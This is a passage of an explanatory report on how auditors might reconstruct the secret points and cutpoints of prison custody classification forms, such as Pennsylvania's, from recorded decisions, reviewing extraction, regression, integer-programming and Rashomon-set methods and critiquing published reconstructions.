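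Every input takes a few values, so the auditor has a finite list of inequalities, one or two for each profile. Komarova shows that the weights consistent with such a list form a convex region, so each weight can lie anywhere in an interval. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data give bounds on a quantity but not its value. Komarova also cites earlier proofs that when all the inputs are discrete, exact recovery is possible only in very special cases.

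Komarova calculates the bounds for an example with two inputs. The first takes whole-number values from −5 to 5 and adds one point per step, which sets the scale. The second runs from 0 to 7 and subtracts half a point per step. The rule also adds a constant of 1.25 points. Komarova assumes that the researcher knows the usual decision for all 88 possible profiles, as if from unlimited data. Even so, the second input could subtract anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.6 points per step, and the constant could be anywhere from 1 to 1.6 points.

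Eleven steps on one input put many profiles close to the cutpoint, which bounds the weights from both sides tightly enough that many auditors would be satisfied. The three-item form is at the other extreme, with bounds on the youth item's weight that run from zero to infinity. Adding the third level lowers the upper bound to the weight of the violent offence. Real forms probably fall between these cases, and an auditor can't tell where in advance, because that depends on the secret weights as well as the number of answers.

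An auditor can easily miss that the decisions may fit a whole region of weights, because standard statistical software reports one number for each weight either way. Logit and probit, the usual models for yes/no outcomes, produce a single point in that region by assuming a particular shape for the errors. In a simulation by Komarova, both gave estimates inside the bounds but far from the true weight.

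Manski's own estimator, maximum score, finds the weights that agree with the most decisions and makes no such assumption. With discrete inputs, it generally returns a set of possible weightings instead of a single one, according to *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2023). *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) describes designs in which even this set does not converge, because the estimator ends up in one of two or four regions at random, however large the sample.

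An auditor can sometimes work out someone's level even when the bounds on the weights are wide. Horowitz and Lee, like Komarova, bound the person's total directly, by finding the lowest and highest totals that any weights consistent with the data would give. If both totals are on the same side of the cutpoint, the level is settled, although no single weight is. If they are on different sides, Horowitz and Lee recommend leaving the person unclassified where that is an option.

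The three-item form shows both outcomes. Suppose the cutpoint is 5 and the file contains every profile except the one with all three facts. Any weights that fit the other seven profiles also put this one at the high level, so its level is determined. If the missing profile is instead the one with only the prior term and youth, some weights that fit the other seven put it at the high level and others don't, so its level is unknown.

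### Predicting levels takes less than finding the points

Machine-learning researchers have worked out how many cases it takes to predict the decisions of an additive rule. They assume that some set of weights fits all the data exactly, as under ideal conditions, and that new people come from the same population as the old ones. A bound in *Optimal learning via local entropies and sample compression* (2017) then gives the share of new people whom the fitted rule will misclassify. With $m$ items and $N$ cases, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most a constant times

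$$\frac{m\log m}{N} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

The $\log m$ is unnecessary for the support vector machine, a standard method that draws the dividing line with the widest gap on either side. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) proves that this method needs at most a constant factor more cases than the best possible method. Doubling the number of items on the form, or halving the error rate, therefore roughly doubles the number of cases needed.

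An item with several answers counts as more than one yes/no item here, because each answer has its own points. The Massachusetts form, for example, has 15 free numbers, not five. But the Pennsylvania researchers had nearly 14,000 initial classifications, which is a lot for a nine-item form. Under ideal conditions, that would probably be enough cases to predict most levels well.

No comparable formula exists for the weights. The 1-1-1 form predicts every decision of the 4-3-2 form, so no number of cases will correct its points. De and colleagues show that very different weights can produce nearly the same decisions. Some additive rules need whole-number weights that grow faster than exponentially with the number of items to get every decision right, but much smaller weights are enough if a few wrong decisions are acceptable.

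A low error rate can also hide a mistake about a rare profile. If one person in 10,000 is under 25 with a prior term and a non-violent offence, a rule that is wrong about everyone with this profile can still be 99.99 percent accurate. An auditor who reports only overall accuracy therefore reveals very little about how the rule treats these people.

### Why wide score bands hide the weights

Pennsylvania's counsellors agreed on the final level in 1992 because the score ranges were wide. Wide ranges also make an auditor's work harder, because a change in an answer reveals something about the points mainly when it changes the level.

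Minimum custody then covered totals from 1 to 13, so four extra points would move a person out of it only if their total was at least 10. If totals were spread evenly across that range, 31 percent of people in minimum custody would move. For the other 69 percent, an auditor comparing two people who differ only in that answer would see the same custody level for both.

If someone's level is the same with and without an answer, that is weak evidence of how many points the answer adds. When the lower of the two totals is 1, it shows only that the answer adds less than 13 points. An auditor who knows the rest of the form can get the exact value from people near the cutoff between minimum and medium. If the answer moves someone with 10 points to medium, it is worth at least 4 points, and if it leaves someone with 9 points in minimum, it is worth less than 5.

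Horowitz and Lee point out that the bounds on the weights would tighten if a researcher knew that every profile's total stayed at least some distance from the cutpoint. They warn that this distance is unknown in practice, and that too large a guess can leave no weights that fit. But on a form with whole-number points and known cutpoints, any total that falls short does so by at least one full point. This minimum gap reduced the small form's candidates to 23.

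More custody levels would also help an auditor. Komarova extends the inequalities to ordered outcomes with unknown cutpoints, where a profile at the top or bottom level gives one inequality and a profile in between gives two, because its total must lie above one cutpoint and below the next. Pennsylvania's initial form apparently chooses among three levels, so only medium-custody prisoners would give two inequalities. If the department split medium custody in two, an auditor would learn more about the weights, but a counsellor's mistake would change a prisoner's level more often.

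The 1992 scoring exercise shows how little decisions can reveal about the rule behind them. Counsellors scored behaviour in earlier custody less consistently than any other item on the initial form, yet an auditor who had only the answers and levels from those scorings could not have ruled out that the item was worth no points. Outsiders know that two of its answers were four points apart only because the evaluators published the figure.

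## Which methods recover a rule, and what does each assume?

If an auditor can choose which cases the tool scores, a few hundred answers may be enough to recover a rule. An auditor who has only past records must also assume something about the errors in them, and each method assumes something different.

### Choosing the test cases

Computer scientists call the recovery of a secret model through queries *model extraction*. They have studied it mainly as an attack on commercial software.

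Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer trying to get past an email filter. The filter adds up weights for the features of a message and blocks it if the total is over a threshold, so it works like a form with two levels. The spammer takes one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and changes the features of the first to match the second, one at a time, until the filter's answer changes. The last feature changed must have some weight. The spammer then adjusts that feature by smaller and smaller amounts until the message is almost exactly at the threshold. From there, the spammer can work out the relative weight of every other feature from how far it has to move to change the answer. A feature that has to move twice as far as another has half the weight.

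This works when features vary continuously. For features that are only present or absent, Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a feature ever affects the result is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A small weight matters only when the other features bring the total to just below the threshold, and finding such a combination may require trying nearly all the possible ones. This is a serious obstacle for a filter with thousands of features, but an auditor could try every combination on a form as short as the Massachusetts one.

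Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked online prediction services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. These services returned a confidence value with each answer, which is as useful to an attacker as the total on a form. Each query gives one equation, so a logistic regression with $d$ inputs takes about $d+1$ queries. With 650 queries to Amazon, costing seven cents, they made a copy that agreed with the original model on every input they tried. Amazon's service also sorted some numeric inputs into bands, as prison forms do with age. The researchers first found the edges of these bands by looking for jumps in the output.

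Hiding the confidence values meant that extraction took more queries, but did not prevent it. With only the final label, Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as extraction with confidence values. Another approach was to train a copy, query the original model on the cases the copy classified with least confidence, and train the copy again. After 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on more than 99 percent of inputs.

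By 2026, researchers could do this to small neural networks, which are much more complicated than any prison form. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), Ito, Miura and Todo extracted image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, using only the labels. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 percent of test inputs, but those inputs were random numbers, not images. Larger networks may be much harder to extract. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a single unit that is almost always switched on can block the attack. The attacker has to find an input that switches the unit off, and such inputs become exponentially harder to find in deeper networks.

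Explanations can reveal more than decisions. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies additive rules whose owner tells people the smallest change that would have altered their result. If the owner measures change by straight-line distance, one explanation is enough to recover all the weights, because the smallest change is at right angles to the line dividing the results, and its direction gives the ratios between the weights. If the owner instead adds up the changes on each input, the attacker may need one more explanation than there are inputs. Both results assume that inputs can take any value, so they don't apply directly to a form with a few possible answers per item. For decision trees, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) analyses how many queries an attacker needs to prove that a recovered model is the right one.

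An auditor of a prison form usually can't use any of these methods. Staff fill in the form for real people from records the auditor can't change, and outsiders can't submit invented files unless the department agrees to score them.

The closest thing to a query in past records is two people who differ in only one answer, or one person whom staff scored twice. In Utah, for example, staff rescore anyone with up to three years left to serve every six months, according to the Utah Department of Corrections' *Inmate Classification* (2026). Some of these people will move into a new age band between two scorings while their other answers stay the same. Comparing those scorings is as good as a query, but the auditor can only use the comparisons that happened to occur, and most will be too far from a cutpoint to change anyone's level.

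### Ordered logit and probit

The standard statistical method for past decisions with ranked outcomes is an ordered regression. It assumes that each person's total $S$ is combined with some random noise before it meets the cutpoints, so the probability of level $k$ is

$$P(L=k) = F(c_{k+1}-S) - F(c_k-S)$$

where $F$ describes how the noise is distributed. If $F$ is the logistic curve, the model is an ordered logit, and if it is the normal curve, an ordered probit. The software looks for the weights and cutpoints that make the recorded levels as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

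A points form has no noise, unlike this model. Suppose the auditor has perfect records from the three-item form, where a violent offence adds 4 points, a prior term 3 and being under 25 adds 2, with cutpoints at 5 and 7. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 with cutpoints of 4.5 and 6.5 classify everyone correctly. Under the logit, someone with a total of 5 then has a 44 percent probability of the correct middle level. Doubling all the weights and cutpoints raises that to 68 percent, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99 percent. Scaling them up further always improves the fit, so there is no best fit, and the coefficients grow until the software stops.

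Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026) prove a general version of this result in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. An ordered logit or probit has a finite best fit if and only if the data "overlap", meaning that no change to the weights and cutpoints can move some cases further inside their recorded levels without moving others towards or across a boundary. Otherwise, the data are "separated". Solving a single linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, shows which is the case.

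Records from an error-free additive form are always separated. If an ordinary ordered logit gives moderate, finite coefficients, which most analysts would find reassuring, no additive rule on those items can reproduce every recorded level. The file may be missing an item, staff may have changed some levels without recording it, the department may have revised the form partway through, or the rule may not be purely additive.

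The reverse inference is weaker, because one coefficient can diverge while the rest stay finite. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) gives an example from a survey in which everyone who had paid the annual user fee at a Texas lake had also visited it. A logit gave the fee a coefficient of 15.98, with a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98. An analyst might conclude that the fee was irrelevant, although paying it predicted a visit perfectly. The same would happen in a prison file if everyone with a recent escape were at level 4. The escape coefficient would diverge even if the other items were full of errors, and an analyst could not tell from it whether the form or an override had put those people there. Rusch and colleagues' package, divoRce, identifies the variables and cases responsible for the divergence.

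Some software hides the signal by penalising large coefficients, which keeps them finite whatever the data. Sablica and colleagues point out that these methods don't show whether an ordinary fit would exist. An auditor should therefore run the linear program separately.

A stricter version of the test can help date a revision. It checks for complete separation, which means that some additive rule reproduces every recorded level. The lake survey would fail it because the user fee predicted only some people's answers. If each year's records pass but the combined records fail, no single additive rule fits all the years. The most likely explanation is that the form changed, although a year can also pass because it has too few cases to contradict any rule.

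When there is noise, the ratios between coefficients estimate the ratios between weights, but only if the noise has the assumed shape and does not depend on people's answers. A missing item can violate the second condition. For example, if a form gives points for being unmarried and the file omits marital status, the coefficient for youth will include part of that item's effect, because young people are less likely to be married.

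### Maximum score

Maximum score finds the weights and cutpoints that reproduce the most recorded decisions, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. If 100 people have the same answers and 93 of them are in medium custody, the method will tend to put that profile in medium and treat the other seven as exceptions.

Taking the majority decision for each profile works only if most of those decisions follow the form, so it fails when staff routinely move one kind of person to a higher classification. It is also unreliable for rare profiles. If only one person has a particular set of answers, that person's record alone determines the result, and no other records can correct an error in it.

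Horowitz and Lee describe two practical drawbacks. Finding the exact best candidate is NP-hard, and published studies have typically had around 1,000 cases and a limited number of weights. The estimates also improve slowly. Where exact recovery is possible, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes eight times as many cases.

The first problem should be milder for a prison form, because people with identical answers can share one term in the calculation. The size of the calculation then depends on the number of distinct sets of answers, not on the nearly 14,000 people in the Pennsylvania file.

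Horowitz and Lee work out the majority decision for each profile and treat it as an inequality that the weights must satisfy, which avoids the search. They offer cautious bounds for small samples, which allow for majorities that are wrong by chance, and tighter bounds that are reliable only in large samples.

With discrete inputs, maximum score can fail to converge however large the sample, but this is probably not a concern here. According to *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, the problem affects only exceptional rules, such as those under which some profile's decisions split exactly evenly. Such rules should be very rare when decisions come from a points form with occasional overrides.

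### Linear and integer programming

If the records contain almost no errors, the auditor can work with the inequalities directly. For the three-item form, let $v$, $p$ and $y$ be the points for a violent offence, a prior term and being under 25. Suppose the auditor knows that the cutpoints are 5 and 7, a "no" scores 0 and all points are whole numbers. A total below 5 is then at most 4, and each profile gives one line of this table.

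| Items with a "yes" | Recorded level | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | Low | $y \le 4$ |
| Prior term | Low | $p \le 4$ |
| Violent offence | Low | $v \le 4$ |
| Prior term, under 25 | Middle | $5 \le p+y \le 6$ |
| Violent offence, under 25 | Middle | $5 \le v+y \le 6$ |
| Violent offence, prior term | High | $v+p \ge 7$ |
| All three | High | $v+p+y \ge 7$ |

This is small enough to solve by hand. Since $v$ and $p$ are each at most 4 and add up to at least 7, they must be 4 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 4.

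- If $v=4$ and $p=3$, then $p+y \ge 5$ requires $y$ to be at least 2, and $v+y \le 6$ requires it to be at most 2.
- If $v=3$ and $p=4$, the same argument with the two items swapped gives $y=2$.
- If both are 4, then $y$ can be 1 or 2.

Exactly four weightings remain possible: (4,3,2), (3,4,2), (4,4,1) and (4,4,2). The real form uses one of them, but the records give no reason to prefer it over the other three.

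For a longer form, a computer does the same by minimising and then maximising each weight subject to all the inequalities. This is a linear program if the points can be any numbers, and an integer program if they must be whole. Here the integer program gives 3 to 4 points for the violent offence, 3 to 4 for the prior term and 1 to 2 for youth. If the points could be fractions, the violent offence and the prior term could each be worth between 2.5 and 5 points, and youth between 0 and 3.5.

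The ranges for single weights don't show how the weights constrain each other. The violent offence could be worth 3 points, and so could the prior term, but they can't both be, because someone with both facts would then have 6 points and not reach the high level. An auditor comparing two items should therefore find the smallest and largest possible difference between their weights. Here, the violent offence could be worth one point more than the prior term, one point less, or the same.

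The inequalities can also classify an unseen case, such as a person with all three facts, without any weights. Otto and colleagues show that this works when the new case equals a suitable combination of old ones. The points of a person with all three facts equal those of someone with a violent offence and a prior term, plus those of someone under 25 with a prior term, minus those of someone with only a prior term. With one cutpoint at 5, the first two totals are at least 5 and the third is below 5, so the result must be above 5. A prisoner or a judge could check this argument by hand, unlike most statistical output.

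The method's weakness is that it treats every record as correct. Suppose the file contains only one person under 25 with a violent offence. Their score put them in the middle level, but staff moved them to high without recording an override. The table's fifth line becomes $v+y \ge 7$, and only the weighting (4,3,3) fits. The auditor would seem to have recovered the form exactly, but the weight for youth would be wrong.

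If a second person with the same answers were still at the middle level, the two records would contradict each other and the program would have no solution, so the auditor would at least know that something was wrong. Many errors in a real file will show up this way, but errors in profiles that only one person has often won't.

One safeguard is to leave out each record in turn and solve again. Without the misleading record, six weightings fit, including the true one, so the apparent precision came from a single record. Another is to allow violated inequalities and look for the weights that violate the fewest, which is the maximum score method written as an integer program.

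### Integer risk scores and the Rashomon set

Another group of methods builds new scoring forms from data, with few items and small whole-number points. These methods usually predict an event, such as whether a patient will die. An auditor can build a surrogate model by using them to predict the risk level the tool assigns.

The best-known early method, RiskSLIM, searches directly for the best whole-number points under limits on their size and on the number of items. *FasterRisk* (2022) starts with decimal weights and adds one item at a time. It then collects a pool of different solutions that do about equally well and rounds them to whole numbers. It can also divide out common factors, so that points of 2, 4 and 6 become 1, 2 and 3.

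The output looks like a real form, so an auditor can easily mistake it for the actual one. These methods favor short forms, so they may drop an item that matters to few people. Few prisoners have escaped, for example, so leaving out escape history lowers overall accuracy only slightly, even though it may decide the level of those who have. The methods also measure fit much as a logit does, so on error-free records larger points keep improving the fit, up to the maximum the analyst allowed. The sizes of the points therefore partly reflect that maximum.

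One way to avoid trusting a single form too much is to find all the forms that do nearly as well, known as the Rashomon set. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) defines this set as all the models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one. For the three-item form with perfect records and a margin of zero, the set is the four weightings above.

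Even a small margin can admit wrong weightings. Suppose that 1 percent of the people in the file are under 25 with only a prior term, that every other profile is more common, and that the auditor accepts 1 percent disagreement to allow for errors in the records. The weightings (4,3,1) and (3,4,3) then also qualify. The first puts these young people at the low level and the second puts them at the high level, while the real form puts them at the middle level.

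Finding every good model is usually impractical, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness*, but it is feasible for some simple model types, such as small decision trees and rule sets. For additive models with whole-number points, researchers more often collect a sample of good models, as *FasterRisk* does with its pool. A sample can prove that two good models disagree about someone, but not that all good models agree.

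Progress has been faster for decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents an algorithm for listing the Rashomon set that a user can interrupt at any point. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, describe an algorithm that regularly finds almost all of the set in a small fraction of the time and memory. Trees fit a form that adds up its items less naturally than points do, because a tree needs a separate branch for each combination of answers that matters. But trees can represent rules that addition cannot, and prison forms contain such rules.

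### Checking a reconstruction

The usual check is to hide some of the cases, fit the rule to the rest and see whether it predicts the hidden ones. Hiding people at random makes this test too easy, because many of them will have the same answers as someone who was not hidden, so a list of past profiles and their levels would pass even though it contains no point values. A better test hides every person with a given profile, so that the rule has to predict levels for combinations that were not used to fit it. Hiding the most recent year as well would test whether the form has changed.

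The result also needs a baseline. Hardyman and colleagues reported that 40 percent of Pennsylvania's new arrivals were in minimum custody, so a rule that sent everyone there would be right 40 percent of the time.

A reconstruction can be highly accurate overall and still have a wrong weight, because Pennsylvania's wide score ranges leave most people far from a cutpoint. Suppose it adds two points too many for an answer that applies to a tenth of the people in minimum custody. With the 1992 ranges and evenly spread totals, the mistake would misclassify only about 1.5 percent of the people in minimum custody. The auditor should therefore report accuracy separately for people whose reconstructed totals are within a few points of a cutpoint, and say how many there are.

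Neither check shows whether the weights are right, since different weights can make the same decisions. To test whether a method recovers the right weights, the auditor can take a published form, invent a population with about as much variety and as many errors as the real file, and calculate everyone's level. The auditor then hides the points, runs the method and compares the points it recovers with the published ones. The Massachusetts form for women is a good choice because the state publishes every number on it.

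Oklahoma's form shows how demanding such a trial can be. In the Oklahoma Department of Corrections (2024) version, a score of up to 10 points is minimum, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is maximum. People aged 37 to 45 get 2 points for age, and those aged 30 to 36 get 3. This one-point difference changes someone's level only if their other answers add up to 8 or 15. If an invented population has few such people, the method will not recover the difference, and it would probably not recover a similar one in a secret form with a similar population.

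On Oklahoma's form, 9 or more points on the first three items alone also leads to maximum custody. Utah's policy has a similar rule for men. They go to level 2, the second most restrictive of four levels, if their total is 22 to 31 or if offence severity and violence in prison together give at least 9 points. Otherwise, a total of 13 to 21 means level 3. An auditor who assumes that a form only adds up points could not reproduce these decisions. The table shows why, using Utah's cutpoints and invented points for four men.

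| | Offence severity | Violence in prison | Convictions and prior terms | Age, stability and gang activity | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man A | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Man B | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 22 | 2 |
| Man C | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| Man D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 15 | 3 |

A and B together have exactly the same answers as C and D together, so under any additive rule the two pairs must have the same combined score. But A and B are both above the line for level 2, and C and D are both below it, so no additive rule can produce these results. If a file contained four such men, the linear program would have no solution, and the auditor might blame recording errors for what is a feature of the form. An integer program can include a second route as an "either/or" condition, but the auditor has to think of it first. Nobody auditing the PACT can safely assume that it has no such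 rule.

Utah is also useful for testing whether a method works on decisions made at different times. The cutpoints in the Utah Department of Corrections' *Inmate Classification* (2024) are the same as in the 2026 version, so decisions made between the two versions probably come from the same rule, as long as the points for each answer didn't change either. The policy prints few of those points, so a complete trial would also need the scoring sheets. Utah's reassessment form has different cutpoints from its initial form, with level 2 for men starting at 23 points instead of 22. An auditor could mix decisions from both forms to test whether the method detects two rules.

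## What did the reconstructions of the Pennsylvania tool find?

Swarup Dhar, Vanessa Massaro, Darakhshan Mir and Nathan Ryan, all then at Bucknell University, studied the PACT in a group of papers from December 2021. They trained models to predict people's custody levels from their records, then examined the models to learn about the tool. They did not try to recover the form's points or cutpoints. *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* uses logistic regression. *Uncertainty in Criminal Justice Algorithms* (Dhar, Massaro and colleagues, 2021) uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Both models use data from the same request and predict levels fairly well, but they give different pictures of what drives the tool. Sex and race rank first in the logistic model and far down the list in the forest.

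### The data request

The researchers originally wanted to know what influences parole. In July 2018 they asked the department for records of everyone in its system in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012 and 2017, including people on parole. Nine months later they got access to data on more than 280,000 people, of whom 146,793 had been in prison in one of those years. Massaro, Mir and colleagues (2024) report in *Counterdata* that the file had over 1,200 variables, ranging from custody levels and disciplinary actions to mental health diagnoses.

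*Analyzing a Carceral Algorithm used by the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections* reports errors, omissions and inaccuracies throughout the data. The logistic models cover only people who were in prison in 2017 and had data for every variable, which left 13,815 people for the initial classification. That is less than a tenth of the 146,793 in the full data, though much of the drop comes from using a single year. The researchers warn that if some kinds of people are more likely to have complete records, the models will be biased as a result.

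The file also lacked several of the answers that counsellors enter on the form, so the researchers used stand-ins.

| Item on the initial form | What the researchers used |
|---|---|
| Severity of current offence | Highest gravity score (1 to 15) that the offence's statute can carry |
| Severity of criminal history | Highest prior record score (1 to 4) that the statute can carry |
| Escape history | Yes/no variables for a first and a fifth escape (the forest also had the second to fourth) |
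| Age | Under 25, over 45, or neither |
| Behaviour in earlier custody | "Institutional adjustment" score, which is probably this item |
| Number of prior commitments | Number of prior commitments |
| Time to expected release | Nothing |
| Marital status | Married, divorced, separated or widowed on arrival |
| Employment | Employed on arrival |

Both models also include race and sex, which are not on the department's list of items. For the yearly form, the models include the number of disciplinary reports, but not the most severe report, programme participation, or work and housing performance.

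The gravity score is a rough measure. Theft of services, for example, carries 1 to 3 points depending on the amount stolen, but the file contained only the statute, so the researchers gave everyone the maximum. A person who stole very little therefore counts the same as one who stole a lot.

The stand-in for criminal history may be worse. The state's list of offences gives each offence a prior record number, which is what a conviction adds to someone's record for later sentencing. The researchers' names for the two variables, off_1_prs_max and off_1_gs_max, suggest that they looked up both numbers for the same conviction. If the person is in prison for that conviction, the criminal history variable measures the current offence a second time and contains nothing about earlier crimes.

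### The logistic models

The researchers fitted three kinds of logistic model for both the initial and the yearly classification. The first sorts people into levels 2 to 5, the second separates level 5 from the rest, and the third separates high custody (levels 4 and 5) from low custody (levels 2 and 3). They left out level 1 because those people are not in a prison. They relied mostly on the third kind, which performed best.

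For the initial classification, this model had a precision and a recall of 0.83, both averaged over the two classes and weighted by class size. Precision is the share of the people a model puts in a class who belong there, and recall is the share of the people in a class whom the model puts there.

Each extra point of institutional adjustment multiplied the odds of high custody by 2.09. The paper describes this as 2.09 times more likely, but odds and probabilities are different. For someone with a 50 percent chance of high custody, an extra point raises the chance to 68 percent. A fifth escape multiplied the odds by 4.01, though very few people had escaped that often. Black people had much higher odds of high custody than non-Black people, and women had much lower odds than men.

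In the yearly classification, each additional disciplinary report multiplied the odds of high custody by 3.49. Women's odds were about a tenth of men's, and the odds for people over 45 were about a quarter of other people's. The researchers caution that staff may write up Black prisoners more readily, so the disciplinary count may be biased.

The researchers also ranked the variables by recursive feature selection, a procedure that repeatedly drops the least useful variable. The top four for initial classification were whether someone was female, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and Hispanic. They concluded that protected traits drive the initial classification more than anything else. Offence gravity, prior record and the number of prior commitments seemed to have little effect, since their odds ratios were close to 1 and their averages were similar in the high and low groups.

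### The random forest

The forest correctly predicted 79 percent of initial levels and 78 percent of yearly levels. Dhar and colleagues measured each variable's importance by how much splitting on it helps the trees separate the custody levels. The table gives their figures for the main variables.

| Variable | Initial level | Yearly level |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional adjustment | 0.236 | Not used |
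| Offence gravity | 0.203 | 0.089 |
| Number of prior commitments | 0.149 | 0.101 |
| Prior record | 0.084 | 0.063 |
| Age | 0.073 (two variables added together) | 0.188 |
| Black | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Female | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Number of disciplinary reports | Not used | 0.435 |

Offence gravity and prior commitments, two of the three variables that hardly mattered in the logistic model, rank second and third here. Sex, which was at the top of the logistic ranking, is near the bottom.

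### Why the two rankings disagree

Part of the answer is that the two measures of importance have opposite biases. A logistic coefficient measures the effect of a one-unit change in a variable. For sex, one unit is the whole difference between men and women, but for offence gravity it is one point on a scale of 15. Even if each gravity point multiplied the odds by only 1.15, the most serious offence would have about seven times the odds of the least serious. The course notebook *Getting familiar with scikit-learn* warns that coefficients are hard to compare directly unless the variables are first put on a common scale. The paper gives its odds ratios per point, so the researchers apparently did not rescale the variables.

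The forest's importance measure favours variables with many possible values, because each extra value gives another chance to find a good split by luck. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, showed this by simulating 1,000 datasets in which none of five variables was related to the outcome. The measure still gave much more importance to the continuous variable and to those with many categories. Institutional adjustment, gravity and prior commitments have many values, while sex has two. Dhar and colleagues split race into five yes/no variables, so each has only two values and race's importance is divided among them.

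Neither ranking is a reliable guide to the form. The 1992 evaluation agrees better with the forest's ranking of offence gravity, since it found that severity contributed heavily to custody level. The form does not score race, so a high rank for race cannot describe the form's points. Race may instead be a proxy for answers that the models lack or measure badly.

Sex is different, because the department adjusted the tool for women in 1997. A single model fitted to men and women together would show that adjustment as a large effect of sex. The logistic ranking could therefore be right about sex, though the department would have introduced that effect deliberately.

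The similar averages for gravity are harder to explain away, since they don't depend on how anyone ranks the variables. If people in high and low custody had offences of nearly the same average gravity, gravity cannot have had a strong, steady effect in that sample. The crude stand-in may have hidden the effect, or gravity may matter only in combination with other answers, which trees can detect but an ordinary logistic model cannot. The researchers could check this by refitting both models without gravity and measuring how much worse their predictions become for people they were not fitted to.

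Institutional adjustment and disciplinary reports mattered a lot in both kinds of model, so the evidence for their importance is stronger. But an item can also look important because the file records it accurately. If the institutional adjustment score comes straight from the form, it will predict levels better than a rough stand-in for another item worth the same number of points. Dhar and colleagues point out that the department has never published how staff arrive at the score.

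### What the accuracy figures are worth

The logistic sample had 1,324 people at level 2, 4,741 at level 3, 7,699 at level 4 and 51 at level 5. Always guessing level 4 would be right 56 percent of the time, and so would always guessing high custody. Recall weighted by class size equals accuracy, so the model's 0.83 for high against low custody means it misclassified 17 people in 100, compared with 44 for always guessing high custody.

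The accuracy is still well short of the perfect fit that error-free records from an additive form would allow, and we cannot tell from it how much of the shortfall comes from the stand-ins and the missing time to release.

The 0.78 for yearly levels is harder to judge. Far fewer people are in high custody by then, so a rule that always predicted a common low level might do nearly as well.

Accuracy is almost useless for judging how well a reconstruction identifies people at level 5, because a rule that never put anyone there would still be right about whether a person belonged there for 99.6 percent of the initial sample. The researchers dealt with such imbalances using SMOTE, which adds artificial people to the smaller group by mixing the characteristics of real ones. Matching the 7,699 people at level 4 requires multiplying the 51 people at level 5 by about 150. SMOTE works on continuous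 variables, so without an adaptation for yes/no answers it can produce impossible values, such as a person who is 40 percent female.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested SMOTE on logistic models that predict ovarian cancer, and in simulations. It did not make the models better at telling the two groups apart, and the models greatly overestimated the chance of being in the smaller group. For Pennsylvania, this means that an auditor should not treat the SMOTE models' output as anyone's actual chance of reaching level 5 or of an override. Any significance test that counts the artificial people as real will also overstate how certain the results are.

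Balancing the data also changes what a score means. The model that predicted level 5 in the yearly classification had a precision and recall of 0.81. If the researchers measured these on balanced data, random guessing would score 0.5. If they used the real population and fewer than 19 percent of it was at level 5, always guessing "not level 5" would score higher than the model.

For the initial classification, the researchers also had to drop several variables to fit the level 5 model, including those for smaller racial groups and for divorced, separated and widowed people. Keeping these variables caused statistical separation, probably because none of the 51 people belonged to these groups.

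### Whom the disparity figures describe

Dhar and colleagues also compared groups directly, without a model. The table shows the percentage of each group with an initial level above 3 and the percentage with an institutional adjustment score above 2, where a higher score is worse.

| Group | Level above 3: group | Level above 3: everyone else | Adjustment above 2: group | Adjustment above 2: everyone else |
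|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 56 | 28 | 54 | 40 |
| Hispanic | 51 | 39 | 52 | 47 |
| Over 45 | 23 | 42 | 25 | 52 |
| Female | 15 | 41 | 45 | 48 |

The researchers note that the comparison for Black people is probably conservative, because "everyone else" includes Hispanic people, who also have high rates.

These figures describe a different set of people from the logistic sample, in which 56 percent were in high custody. Here the overall share in high custody must lie between the two percentages in each row, so it is at least 39 percent (from the Hispanic row) and at most 41 percent (from the row for women).

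The two samples may differ because the logistic models use only 2017 data, while the table may cover all five years. The logistic models also require complete records and leave out level 1, which the table may include. Because the samples differ, the 56 and 28 percent figures shouldn't be combined with the logistic odds ratios as if they described the same prisoners.

Both samples also have far more people in high custody than the 17 percent at level 4 that the department aimed for in 2000. One likely reason is that the samples are snapshots of people in prison, and people with long sentences are much more likely to be there on any given date. Some records may also contain the level 4 that new arrivals automatically receive, which the logistic paper mentions to explain why people's levels tend to fall later.

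The table is still good evidence that Black prisoners in this file were about twice as likely as others to be in high custody. It is also evidence that the adjustment score differs by race, which matters because that score had a large effect in both kinds of model. What such gaps can show about the form itself is a separate question.

Dhar and colleagues then calculated the same rates from the forest's predictions, and these matched the real rates to two decimal places. They concluded that their model is as fair, or unfair, as the PACT. But a model that misclassifies one person in five would rarely match eight group rates so closely on new people. They probably applied the forest to the people it was trained on, whose levels a forest can often reproduce almost perfectly.

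### The override figures

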